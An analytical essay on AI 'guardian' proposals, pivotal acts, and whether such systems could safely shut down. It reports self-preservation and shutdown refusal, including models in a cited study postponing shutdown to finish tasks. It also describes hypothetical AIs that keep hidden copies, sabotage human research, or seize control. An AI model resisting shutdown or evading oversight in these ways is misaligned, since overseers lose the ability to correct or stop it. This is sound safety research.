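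The Gatekeeper may even have to watch people's minds. Some people in Tegmark's egalitarian society live almost entirely in virtual reality. He thought uploading their minds would be a natural next step, and he saw no clear obstacle to expanding an uploaded mind until it could improve itself into a superintelligence. The Gatekeeper would then have to limit how intelligent a person could become.

Tegmark recognised that such a system would be controversial. People might be trapped in the Solar System for ever if spreading life through the cosmos required a superintelligence's help. The Gatekeeper also wouldn't stop them from doing anything else, including causing great suffering or driving themselves extinct. Extinction would guarantee its success, since nobody would be left to build a rival. Only its instruction to interfere as little as necessary would weigh against causing that extinction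 itself.

Tegmark's "protector god" looks after people by secretly making small interventions that improve their lives. In the 1930s, for example, it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. To stay undetected, it might also limit human technology so that its own remains far enough ahead. Tegmark noted that, apart from the hiding, it resembles Goertzel's nanny.

The Gatekeeper has no end date, and Tegmark thought it might keep people in charge of their society "rather indefinitely". Its one goal, preventing another superintelligence, also rules out the kind of handover that Goertzel planned, even to a wiser and kinder system. If its makers made a mistake, the Gatekeeper would stop everyone from building a stronger system to correct it.

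### Weaker guardians and an uploaded king

Turchin and colleagues looked for guardians that people could control more easily. They call a safety measure local if it makes one AI system safe, and global if it keeps every AI on Earth from being dangerous. They sort global measures into four groups: banning advanced AI, letting the first advanced AI prevent any others, relying on many AI systems to police one another, and making people part of AI.

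They suggest that a nanny could have any of four levels of intelligence. The lowest would be a worldwide surveillance system that enforced a ban on self-improving AI without being very intelligent. An international project could build a more capable one from neural networks, with vast knowledge but little ability to reason about new problems. A network of narrow AI systems, each able to do only certain tasks, could serve as a police force. Goertzel's nanny is the most intelligent, and they think it would be as hard to control as any other very capable AI.

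Turchin and colleagues hoped for a guardian strong enough to control AI research but weak enough for people to control. Such a guardian may not exist, because a system clever enough to catch every rival, even a patient one, may be too clever for people to control.

Turchin and colleagues' plan for keeping the neural-network version weak is also doubtful. They thought it couldn't improve itself because its parts would be opaque, and couldn't escape onto the internet because it would be enormous. But developers can improve a neural network without understanding it, for example by training a larger one. They themselves say elsewhere in the paper that an AI might start to improve itself even if nobody designed it to.

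In one variant, the guardian is an uploaded human mind. Running on fast hardware, it could become an "AI king" whose main mission is to prevent the creation of other AIs. Its advantage would come from speed rather than from redesigning its own mind, and Turchin and colleagues expected it to stay aligned with human values. They acknowledged that the idea would be controversial for technical, political and moral reasons.

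The survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy gives reasons to doubt that a human mind would be a safe choice. People have a long record of abusing power, and fairly small brain injuries can change their behaviour greatly, so a slightly faulty copy of a decent person might not be decent. A king running at a thousand times the speed of a human brain would live through 200,000 years in a 200-year term, and nobody knows how anyone's values would change in that time. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought uploads might gain us some time, but expected other AI systems to outpace uploads eventually. The king, like the nanny, would then struggle to stay ahead.

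### Who decides when the guardian leaves

The designs differ in who can end the guardian's rule, what comes next and how much it has to watch.

| Design | Who ends its rule | What replaces it | What it must monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | The nanny itself, within 200 years | A more intelligent AI | Any technology that could threaten its goals |
| Gatekeeper | Nobody | Nothing, because it stays | Everyone who could create a superintelligence, perhaps by expanding their own mind |
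| Surveillance system or AI police | The governments that run it | Whatever they choose | Everyone who could build self-improving AI |
| Uploaded king | The king, unless somebody can remove it | Not specified | Everyone who could build a competing AI |

Goertzel's temporary nanny is the only one of these guardians with an end date, but people have no independent way to enforce it. They could not build anything strong enough to remove a nanny that stayed in power past that date, because one of its goals is to prevent such technology. Governments could more easily switch off a surveillance system or an AI police force, but they might refuse to because either would be useful against political opponents.

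A fixed date is also a poor substitute for an exit condition, because the world may be no safer when that date arrives. Goertzel dealt with this by requiring a successor, so that the world would always have a guardian. He did not say what the more sophisticated condition for ceding control might be.

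## 2015 to 2026: one intervention, then shutdown

Anyone who installs an AI Nanny has to trust it for up to 200 years. A pivotal act would require trust for a much shorter time. An AI system would carry out one task that transformed humanity's prospects, then shut down, perhaps within days.

Yudkowsky set out the idea in 2015 in Arbital's *Pivotal act*, which defines a pivotal act as one that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". He made the definition strict because he expected people to stretch the term to cover whatever they already wanted to work on. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis don't qualify, because neither would solve the alignment problem.

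Yudkowsky had compared the danger from aggressors to a card game in 2001, and Arbital has a fuller version. Someone deals from a deck with a few aces among many ordinary cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for bad ones, and the dealing continues until an ace or some other card ends the game. Ordinary cards are lesser AI systems, such as chess programs and voice assistants. Companies may sell thousands of these first, but the aces remain in the deck. A joker that kept anyone from ever drawing an ace would matter enormously, though not necessarily for the better. A card that changed the aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red would be a pivotal act. Raising the red share from 50 to 51 per cent would be very welcome but would not qualify, and neither would slowing the dealer by 1 per cent.

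The card game also shows why delay alone is not enough. If one ace in ten is red, the chance that the first ace is red is 10 per cent, whether it turns up next week or in thirty years. Waiting helps only if somebody changes the deck in the meantime. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) objects to people using the term for anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay can count if it comes with a second plan that uses the time. For example, a six-year delay is enough if the second plan will work as long as humanity survives those six years.

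### A machine with one job

A system that does one thing might be much easier to align than one that governs. A governing AI needs to know what people value in almost every area of life, which made coherent extrapolated volition so difficult. A system with one technical task might only need to finish it without killing anyone or disturbing much else. It would also only have to stay aligned until the task was done.

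According to Arbital, the central question about limited AI is which pivotal act would make an AI much safer to build if the AI did only that act. The answer is not obvious, because most interesting tasks require general intelligence, and many raise hard questions about what people want. It is easy to make a useless machine perfectly safe, and Arbital's example is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. A more serious example is a tightly confined AI that can only prove mathematical theorems chosen in advance, but nobody knows which theorems would save the world.

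Even if developers found a suitable task, they would still have to decide what the AI should leave behind when it shut down. It could leave nothing, something that enforces a ban on rivals, or people better able to protect themselves.

### If the AI leaves nothing behind

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is an AI that destroys the specialised chips developers use to train large AI systems. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a post written after the release of GPT-5, describes a later variant in which the AI subtly alters the chips so that nobody can train AI on them. Yudkowsky has called the example unrealistic and uses it partly for that reason.

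If the AI did this and then deleted itself, engineers would still know how to make chips, and researchers would still know how to train AI systems. The post's question is what would stop them from building new chips.

Replacing the destroyed chips might take years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes chipmaking as among the most complex industrial processes ever developed. But others might not have to replace all the chips they had lost. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a dangerous project that needed 100,000 chips on the day the AI destroyed them would need about 400 after five years and two after ten. At the fastest, it would need fewer than 30 after two years.

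Progress would surely slow if researchers had no chips for experiments, so the danger would return more slowly than these figures suggest. But even with a much slower decline, a half-recovered industry could restore the whole threat. Destroying chips would also leave already trained AI models intact. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Some owners would presumably hide their new chips to keep them from being destroyed like the old ones.

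An intervention that leaves nothing in place therefore only delays the danger. When the delay ended, humanity would again face one risky project after another, as in Dewey's calculation, with no guardian to stop them.

### If it leaves an enforcer

Yudkowsky has also described a stricter version, in which the AI leaves behind machines that stop anyone from building a system with more than one networked chip. He thought this version would suspend AGI development indefinitely, until somebody unlocked it.

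These machines would have to survive attempts to disable them and find every forbidden computer, including cleverly disguised ones. They would also need to keep up with research. Barnett warns that a single consumer chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, which would make a rule against two chips useless. The machines would then need the judgement to change their rule, or someone would have to change it for them.

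Machines that can adapt in this way are a guardian, even if they are much less intelligent than the AI that made them, and that AI hands its power to them when it shuts down. If people update the machines instead, those people share that power, and whoever controls the unlocking decides when the guardian's rule ends.

A fairly stupid enforcer has advantages over a superintelligence, since it has no grand plans and cannot talk anyone into anything. But it would be poor at telling a weapon from a hospital's computer, and nobody could reason with it after a mistake. Arbital lists preventing all hostile superintelligences as a possible pivotal act, but adds that in the "nice case" the prevention would be only temporary, which means something else must be ready when it ends.

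### Fifty researchers with centuries to think

The most promising thing the AI could leave behind is people who can solve the problem themselves. Arbital suggests making some humans far more intelligent, or uploading researchers into computers. In its example, a limited AI builds a brain scanner and uploads fifty researchers, who then think 10,000 times faster than ordinary people.

At that speed, one day gives each researcher 10,000 days of work, or about 27 years. Thirty days give each about 820 years, and the whole group about 41,000. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that human science could solve alignment if it had 100 years and unlimited retries. The uploads would each have 100 years of work time in less than four days.

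A month's respite could therefore be enough, though it would hardly help ordinary researchers. The AI's task would also have a clear end, because the fifty uploads would no longer need it once they were running properly. It could then shut down while they worked. This example fits the plan of one intervention followed by shutdown better than any other in this debate.

The example assumes a lot. The AI has to copy brains accurately enough that a decent person remains decent. The uploads then have to stay sane and cooperative for centuries while the outside world seems almost to stand still. If their managers took four hours to answer a question, the uploads would experience a wait of about four and a half years.

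Experiments would also slow the uploads down, because faster minds do not make other computers faster. An hour-long test on outside machines would feel like more than a year to the uploads. Their retries would be limited, since in thirty days they could run only 720 such tests one after another, though they could run more in parallel. The uploads would gain most if they could solve alignment largely by thinking, and Arbital acknowledges that they might fail.

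Uploading researchers also does not stop anyone else from building a dangerous superintelligence. A rival that appeared on the twentieth day could end the project. If the uploads succeeded, they would have a design for an aligned superintelligence, but its owners would still face the question of whether it could step back while others could build a dangerous one. The uploads might instead stop rivals themselves, since fifty people who can do decades of planning in a day could outmanoeuvre any government. Everyone else would then depend on the uploads' restraint, much as people would depend on Turchin and colleagues' "AI king".

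The same holds for any government or international agency that an AI strengthened before leaving. Such a body can take over from the AI only if it can find and stop rivals, which gives it much of a guardian's power. Smarter humans could also add risk, because intelligence that helps with alignment also helps with building a rival.

### Safe from rivals, but still in a hurry

Even if all competition ended, people might not have much time to think. The successful project, or the public it answers to, may still feel compelled to launch a more powerful AI quickly. Thomas Cederborg, whose objection to one version of coherent extrapolated volition Yudkowsky had accepted, calls this "internal time pressure".

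In one of his scenarios, someone called Dave launches an AI that permanently closes all competing projects. It also ensures that the next system will pursue exactly the aims its designers give it. The United Nations Security Council has approved the launch, and a worldwide electorate will choose the aims. Nearly all the proposals are excellent, but one has a flaw nobody has noticed. It would lead humanity to die out over a few dozen generations, contentedly and without coercion. If the voters hurry, they may choose that proposal before anybody finds the flaw.

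Cederborg's scenario assumes the hurry, so it is not evidence of how likely one is. There are plausible causes, though. Millions of people would be dying of diseases that a superintelligence could cure, and each faction might fear that another would seize the decision. Dave could have told his AI to enforce a long wait, but then it would have had to stay and overrule the people it was protecting. Cederborg concluded that researchers should start looking for flaws in proposed aims now, without counting on a pivotal act to give them time later.

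### When the first system is only slightly ahead

A single act is most plausible if one AI leaps so far ahead that nobody can resist it or rebuild. The 2024 post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* instead predicts a slower takeoff, in which several projects improve at similar rates and the leader can do little more than sabotage the others' software. The other projects' staff could start again somewhere else, so the leader would have to keep watching them after its pivotal act.

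According to the post, the people in charge also probably wouldn't dare to try. They might hesitate until their AI had explained what would happen if such systems spread. Governments might be bolder, but their attempts would be more likely to start a nuclear war. One commenter feared that people would keep delaying the act because it was dangerous, and that it would become more violent the longer they waited. The person who finally acted might also be the least suited to do it.

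The post expresses hope that the governments enforcing a moratorium would also use their AI systems to work out how to give an AI good values of its own, and then launch a superintelligence that no longer took orders. Under this plan, the surveillance ends when that superintelligence takes over as a new and more powerful guardian.

Another commenter pointed out that people use "pivotal act" both for taking control of the world forever and for preventing anyone else from doing so in the foreseeable future. Prevention may be much easier to start, but it is harder to end, because the absence of a rival so far is only a reason to continue.

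### Critch's case against planning such an act

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that merely planning a pivotal act does harm, whereas many other objections concern what would happen after one. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted the first developer of safe AGI to shut down all other projects by force, through sabotage, propaganda or threats.

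He accepted most of their reasoning, including that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world let other projects continue after the first safe one, some project would probably build an unsafe system eventually. But he denied that the first developer must therefore attack the others. He thought its AI would probably show surprising abilities well before it reached AGI. The developer could demonstrate these to influential outside skeptics, who could then help bring in regulation.

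A company that planned an attack would have to hire people willing to be hostile to the rest of the world. Other organisations would not want to work with it. As it grew, its employees would suspect one another of disloyalty, and once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Staff who left would know about the plan. Competitors who heard about it would fear for their property and even their lives, and would take more risks to get ahead.

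A promise to shut the AI down afterwards does little to address this. Competitors would react to the plan long before they could see whether the promise was kept, as Hanson had predicted people would react to an "act of war".

Critch wanted humanity to be able to disable AI hardware in an emergency, such as a dangerous system escaping onto the internet, but he objected to AI companies planning to build and use this capability. He later proposed "pivotal processes", in which many people and institutions share the work. But an authority that can disable any AI project in the world is itself powerful, and it has to remain in place as long as emergencies are possible.

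His critics mostly doubted that anyone else would act. One commenter wrote that people who discuss pivotal acts imagine a world in which hardly any institution takes the danger seriously, so it doesn't help to tell them that this is a job for the United Nations. The commenter agreed that openly advocating aggressive acts was harmful, but added that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another reader saw a trade-off between technical and political ability, since a team with stronger technology needs fewer allies, and vice versa. Critch liked this framing.

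Nate Soares, then the head of Yudkowsky's institute, answered the broader complaint that a small group should not have so much control. He agreed that healthy worldwide cooperation would be better. Without it, he thought, whoever could prevent the catastrophe would have to do so. In his view, that group should end the immediate danger, leave no "fingerprints" on the future, and pass the larger questions to some process that lets humanity mature. It should not impose its own moral opinions, or even those of everyone now alive, because people's morals can improve.

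Soares was optimistic that such a group would give up its power. A team able to solve alignment and end the danger would need unusual competence and good sense, and he expected people with those qualities to see why they should not rule. This is the weakest part of his reply, because brilliant engineers can be poor at giving up power, and if the AI is obedient, its owners may overrule the engineers. His process would also have to hold off rivals while it helped humanity mature.

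In the LessWrong discussion of Critch's post, one reader asked what the team was supposed to do after destroying everyone's chips, since every government on Earth would consider the team an enemy and try to destroy it. If the AI had already shut down, the team would have nothing to defend itself with. If the AI was still running, it would be protecting the team against the whole world, and a government that captured it could use it for other purposes.

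The dispute depends heavily on whether governments can act in time. Barnett, who works at the same institute as Soares, thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today but might if they came to believe the alternative was catastrophe. His view gives some support to Critch's hope that evidence can change minds, but it is also consistent with Soares's fear that the evidence will come too late.

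### An AI whose goal is to shut down

Any plan for one intervention needs an AI that will switch off afterwards. Coherent extrapolated volition included an orderly shutdown, but many researchers expect advanced AI to resist, because a system that is off cannot pursue its goals. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proved three theorems suggesting that AI agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent people from pressing a shutdown button or to cause them to press it, even when the agents must give something up to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replies that the assumptions behind such worries need more defence before they can support fears of human extinction.

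One response, proposed in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024), is to give an AI shutdown as its only final goal. People would put obstacles between the AI and its off switch, then remove them once it had done useful work. For example, the switch might be in a safe with a coded lock. An AI that could not break the code would work in exchange for access. If it had secretly become an expert hacker, it would open the safe and switch itself off, so the dangerous ability would trigger the shutdown.

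*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea by placing one sealed computing environment inside another. The inner one is deliberately weak, and an AI that breaks out of it finds a simple off switch. The outer one is as strong as its designers can make it. For example, people could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits, so an AI that gained free access to the internet could immediately get the shutdown it wanted. The AI would also have a secondary goal, such as being helpful, to pursue while it could not shut down.

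Both designs are for AI systems that people want to use at a limited level of ability, not for a guardian. Conitzer calls the shutdown goal a failsafe in case the AI is more powerful than its makers expected.

### Would it finish the job first?

A system strong enough to stop every rival would probably get past such obstacles at once. Stopping rivals may require hacking, escaping confinement and outwitting people, which are the abilities the tripwires should detect. The AI would therefore switch itself off before it had protected anybody, and the pivotal act would fail completely. Goldstein and Robinson accept that a highly capable AI may shut down immediately, but they think its makers should be relieved to have learned of their mistake with so little harm.

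The makers could try to build an obstacle that even a superintelligence could not overcome, but the AI might then frighten or trick people into pressing the button for it. Goldstein and Robinson suggest discouraging this with a slow shutdown, which would leave a misbehaving AI with too little computing power to speed up the process. They admit that it may be impossible to build an obstacle that stops a superintelligence.

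Reversing the order of the goals, so that the AI must make the world safe from rivals before it shuts down, causes the opposite problem. Goldstein and Robinson describe an AI that has to make at least a thousand paperclips. After making a million, it is 99.999 per cent sure of success, but it can always become slightly surer by making more or counting them again. An AI told to stop all rivals would have much more reason for doubt, since someone could always be hiding a computer. It could keep running for centuries without disobeying its instructions.

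The task therefore needs an end the AI can recognise. A deadline would help, as would a limited job such as uploading fifty people. "Make sure there are no more rivals" is about the worst instruction to combine with a shutdown goal, even though it describes what people want from a guardian.

Conitzer does consider an AI that finishes its work before shutting down, but lists this as a danger. Earlier training might have taught the AI to complete every objective, so it might postpone shutdown and make major changes in the world to do its secondary task well. Someone planning a pivotal act would want that delay, but would have to keep it from growing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adds one way it could grow. If training rewards an AI for steps towards shutdown, the AI may come to value the steps themselves and delay shutdown to take more of them.

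Conitzer also worries that a helpful AI might find a way to switch itself off only after people had depended on it for years, perhaps for their survival. If that AI were a guardian, its shutdown would leave them facing rivals they had never learned to stop.

Present AI systems are much weaker than any guardian, but some put unfinished work ahead of an order to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted seven models during programming tasks with shutdown requests, which the models could confirm were genuine by checking a digital signature. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. In between 12 and 26 per cent of the refusals, depending on the setting, the model explained that the task mattered more. In others, it said the work was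 nearly finished. One model, Kimi K3, confirmed that a request was genuine and then asked to postpone shutdown because it had not submitted its completed repair.

The explanations may not be the real causes, and the rates are low. But a guardian would have to make the right decision on its only try, and nobody could correct a mistake.

The guardian would also have to ignore forged shutdown requests, because sending one could be a rival's easiest way to remove it. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and hid fake requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Claude Fable 5 stopped in only one, but without the check it also failed to comply with 23 per cent of ordinary requests on the same set of tasks. Signatures make both mistakes rarer, but they also give whoever holds the signing key the power to shut the guardian down.

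### How would anyone know it had gone?

Even if the AI announced that it had finished and its computers went idle, people would still need to know that no copy was running elsewhere.

Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of an AI model an unsolved problem. A leading open model takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive. Ordinary training spreads many copies across different machines and saves earlier versions. Even with tamper-proof records, someone might have extracted the model through weaknesses in the hardware, which would be easiest for the developers themselves. A government could delete every copy it had and still be unable to prove this to another government.

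Barnett writes about dangerous models, but the problem is just as serious for a benevolent one. A stolen copy of the guardian could become a rival if the thief managed to change its aims. Other countries might also assume that its makers had kept a copy, and build their own superintelligence in response.

A guardian could also leave copies or successors on purpose. If it cared about people and expected rivals to return, it might think a hidden copy was a sensible precaution, so good aims don't guarantee that it has gone. Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI seeking only temporary shutdown might set up defences for while it is "asleep", so they see advantages in making permanent shutdown the goal. Even then, the AI might create other systems that did not share the goal. They expect it to be careful about this because, like humans, it would risk losing control of its creations, and it might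 therefore make them shutdown-seeking too. That is reasonable if the AI fears what its creations might do, but less reassuring if it wants them to carry on its work.

People tempted to build a rival might hold back if they suspected the guardian was still watching. But everyone else would have to live with the same suspicion, and sooner or later someone would test it.

To settle the matter, people would need to search the world's computers, and perhaps places beyond Earth, for a system that might be far too good at hiding for them to find. That is at least as hard as finding a rival's secret project. A society that could do it would already have the monitoring needed to replace the guardian, though it would still need a way to stop whatever it found.

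## Since 2019: why a temporary guardian may be unable to leave

Plans for a temporary guardian assume that the danger from rivals will eventually pass, or shrink until people can manage it themselves. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gave a general reason to doubt this. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and he thought humanity had avoided a black one through luck.

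His main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through some metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret, but other scientists would soon have worked it out. Governments could have closed physics departments, confiscated glass and batteries and spied on everyone, but extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious would still have destroyed many cities.

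Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

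A period of vulnerability can end if someone invents affordable protection or if people lose the technology needed to do the damage. If neither happens, the world is "permanently vulnerable". Policing and governance can stabilise such a world, but only while they continue. Bostrom named AI among the technologies that might produce a black ball. If superintelligence is one, a guardian that waits for the danger to pass may never be able to leave.

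He considered two alternatives to continuous policing and found little promise in either. Halting technological development would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere, which he thought would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives would have to work on almost everyone, because one determined person might be enough to destroy civilization. He estimated that halving the number of people willing to do so might reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent.

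That leaves extremely effective policing, together with global governance strong enough to compel states. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems analyse the recordings, and officers can send a drone to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. But it would have to run every year, and a guardian doing the same job would have to stay as long as the job lasted.

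### How AI could hold an order in place

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that institutions run by AI could act consistently for centuries, which human institutions rarely do. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, restates their argument step by step in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose a dominant power wants to preserve a constitution. It builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce that constitution and gives it the means, for example by making every military and police robot answer to it. The power stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all. The working copies may change as they learn, so the power regularly reloads the original to check that they still follow the constitution. Forethought compares this to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander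 Hamilton to ask what they meant in the US Constitution.

Several things that broke up past regimes would then no longer do so. Rulers would no longer die, or could leave power to successors designed to share their values. Superintelligent planning would prevent most blunders, and new inventions would eventually stop appearing because nearly everything possible would already have been invented.

Finnveden and his co-authors define lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. By this definition, a feature can be locked in even if it is still possible to change it. Forethought points out that in some of the most important cases, powerful people could change course but never will. A guardian that could shut down at any time, but always has a good reason not to, would fit this description.

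Robin Hanson, who had called Yudkowsky's plan an act of war, doubted that lock-in could last for ever. He argued in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That is far too late for anyone who hopes a guardian will leave within a few lifetimes. Hanson also noted that William MacAskill, who worries about lock-in, wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. A power that can do this for a century could probably do it for a million years.

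However, the same methods could preserve a promise to leave. A constitution can include an expiry date, and an AI that faithfully enforced the rest of it would enforce that too. Lock-in technology therefore makes a permanent guardian possible but not inevitable. Still, when the time comes, even a guardian that sincerely wants to leave may think that leaving would be a mistake.

### Rivals get cheaper while the guardian waits

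A rival becomes cheaper to build as people find better algorithms and training data. Barnett puts the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given ability at a factor of 3 to 60, a range that covers widely differing estimates. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects estimates near the bottom of Barnett's range. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, supports the top, but only for reaching an ability that somebody else has already reached. A rival would be catching up in this way, because the guardian would already have proved that superintelligence is possible.

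If the computing needed to reach a given level of performance fell tenfold each year, it would fall a millionfold in six years. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with the modest differences in design between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models released almost six years apart. It suspects that better data explains much of the gain, and that some improvements help mainly in large projects. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design in a small training run, and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. A secret project in a warehouse would be too small to get some of these savings.

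Small projects can also use less computing through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, called the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability for 3 per cent of the computing. If a guardian suppressed every other advanced system, the guardian itself would be the best teacher left, and whatever it wrote for the public might help somebody imitate it.

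Abilities also spread when developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, such models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index of ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the gap in hacking and other cyber skills was six to seven months in October, and that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the best systems within a year. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are private, so public tests may understate how far open models lag. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove its guardrails.

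These figures come from a busy, unrestricted industry. A guardian that restricted chips and research would slow the fall in costs, perhaps greatly. It could hardly reverse the fall, because it could not make people forget a better algorithm without doing things to them that they would never accept. When the guardian left, the industry would resume from the lower cost, and somebody might reach the guardian's level within months rather than decades.

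### A guardian with its own alignment problem

If rivals keep improving, any guardian, like Goertzel's nanny, must either fall behind or improve itself and risk losing its aims. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI able to improve itself would have the same reason to fear a smarter successor as people have to fear a smarter AI.

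Salib argues that an AI may not be able to copy its goals into a new version, because what an AI learns to care about can differ from what its training rewarded. He describes an AI trained to open chests with keys, in surroundings where keys were always scarce. When it was moved to a place with more keys than chests, it kept collecting every key, although the extra ones were useless. An AI can copy the formula that calculated its rewards, but its real goals are spread across billions of numbers that neither it nor anyone else can read. A successor trained on the same formula might come to care about something else.

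Salib imagines an AI that was trained to make paper clips and came to value bending metal. Its more capable successor discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but it is a disaster by its predecessor's values.

Three abilities determine what an AI will do: seeing this risk, improving itself and aligning what it creates. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, because seeing the risk is easiest and alignment is hardest. An AI that had the first two abilities but not the third would want to pause. He therefore predicted that progress would level off at about human level if AI systems had any say in it. Progress has continued well beyond the GPT-4 generation he examined, but people have been making the decisions, so this hardly tests his argument.

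Part of Salib's argument does not apply to a guardian. His AI fears replacement partly because it wants to be the one bending the metal. An aligned guardian cares about people's safety, so it would willingly let a better protector replace it. Salib accepts that an AI might do this if its successor shared its highest priorities. But the guardian would still have difficulty passing on its goals to a successor.

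Finnveden and his co-authors suggest reloading the original AI. It can check a copy about as intelligent as itself, but a much more intelligent successor might deceive the original as easily as it could deceive people.

A guardian that found a reliable way to align its own successors would probably have solved the problem that makes most rivals dangerous, and it could publish the solution. Careful developers could then build safe systems, although publication would not stop people who wanted a system to do harm. If the guardian did not find a way, it would have a strong incentive to stop everyone else's progress so that it could safely remain as it was. Salib thinks cautious AI systems might do this to human researchers by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or producing false results that lead to no progress.

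### A ban can block the way out

Open restrictions on research are more respectable than sabotage but, as with Goertzel's nanny, they can keep people from learning what they need to know before the guardian leaves. This includes how to align powerful AI, recognise dangerous projects and defend against the ones they miss. People are likely to learn much of this from experiments with powerful AI, which the restrictions could prevent.

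Bostrom's answer to this sort of problem is "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Dangerous and protective technologies are harder to separate in AI. Salib thinks that anyone looking for a way to align a powerful system will probably discover many ways to make systems more powerful and unsafe. A ban strict enough to prevent those discoveries might also prevent people from finding a way to align such a system.

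The guardian could do the research itself and give people the results. But people would then depend on protections they could not check or repair, which is a poor basis for independence.

The need for secrecy makes it harder for a guardian to leave. In the story of easy nuclear weapons, Szilard cannot get his colleagues to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. A guardian preparing to leave would face the same problem, because inspectors cannot look for the crucial steps in building a superintelligence without knowing what those steps are. If the guardian trained ten thousand inspectors, all of them would know roughly how to build a rival, and some would eventually take that knowledge to other jobs.

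### Losing the habit of governing

People could also lose the ability to manage dangerous technology through lack of practice. Laws against dangerous projects would remain, but no official would ever have had to decide on weak evidence whether to raid a laboratory, because the guardian would have settled every such case first.

A successful guardian also removes people's motive to learn to do its job. Bostrom expects the public to accept drastic measures after a few cities are destroyed, but fears that the will to act may never appear without such evidence. A guardian that catches every dangerous project early prevents that evidence from appearing. After sixty years without a disaster, a finance minister would have to ask for a great deal of money to duplicate a service that the guardian already provides better and for free.

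Even a visible threat may not be enough to make countries cooperate. Both sides in the Cold War accepted for decades that nuclear weapons might annihilate them, and Bostrom notes that they still achieved only limited disarmament. He adds that international agreements take years to explain, negotiate and set up, and that one country may turn against an agreement while another is coming to support it. If people began this work only after the guardian announced its departure, they would probably be too late.

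Goertzel's comparison with a nanny is misleading in one respect. People expect children to grow up because earlier children did, but there is no precedent for humanity maturing under a guardian.

If people are ready only when they can do the guardian's job as well as it can, they will never be ready, because it is far more capable than they are. Being ready has to mean being able to do the job well enough, and someone has to decide what is enough.

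### The guardian marks its own work

In most designs, the guardian decides when to step back. Only the guardian knows how many projects it has stopped and how close they came to succeeding, so even people with a formal right to overrule it would have to rely on its evidence.

Suppose an honest guardian has found no dangerous project for twenty years. People may have lost interest in building superintelligence, or they may be waiting for the guardian to leave. The record would look the same in both cases, and the guardian could find out which was true only by leaving.

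It is also difficult to establish that a risk is very small. Bostrom warns that when an analysis finds only a negligible chance of disaster, a hidden flaw in the analysis may be the greater danger. He cites the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo, which was far more powerful than its designers had calculated. If a guardian calculates that the yearly risk of disaster after it leaves would be one in a thousand, but there is a one in fifty chance that the calculation is badly wrong, it does not know that the risk is so low.

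### One more year

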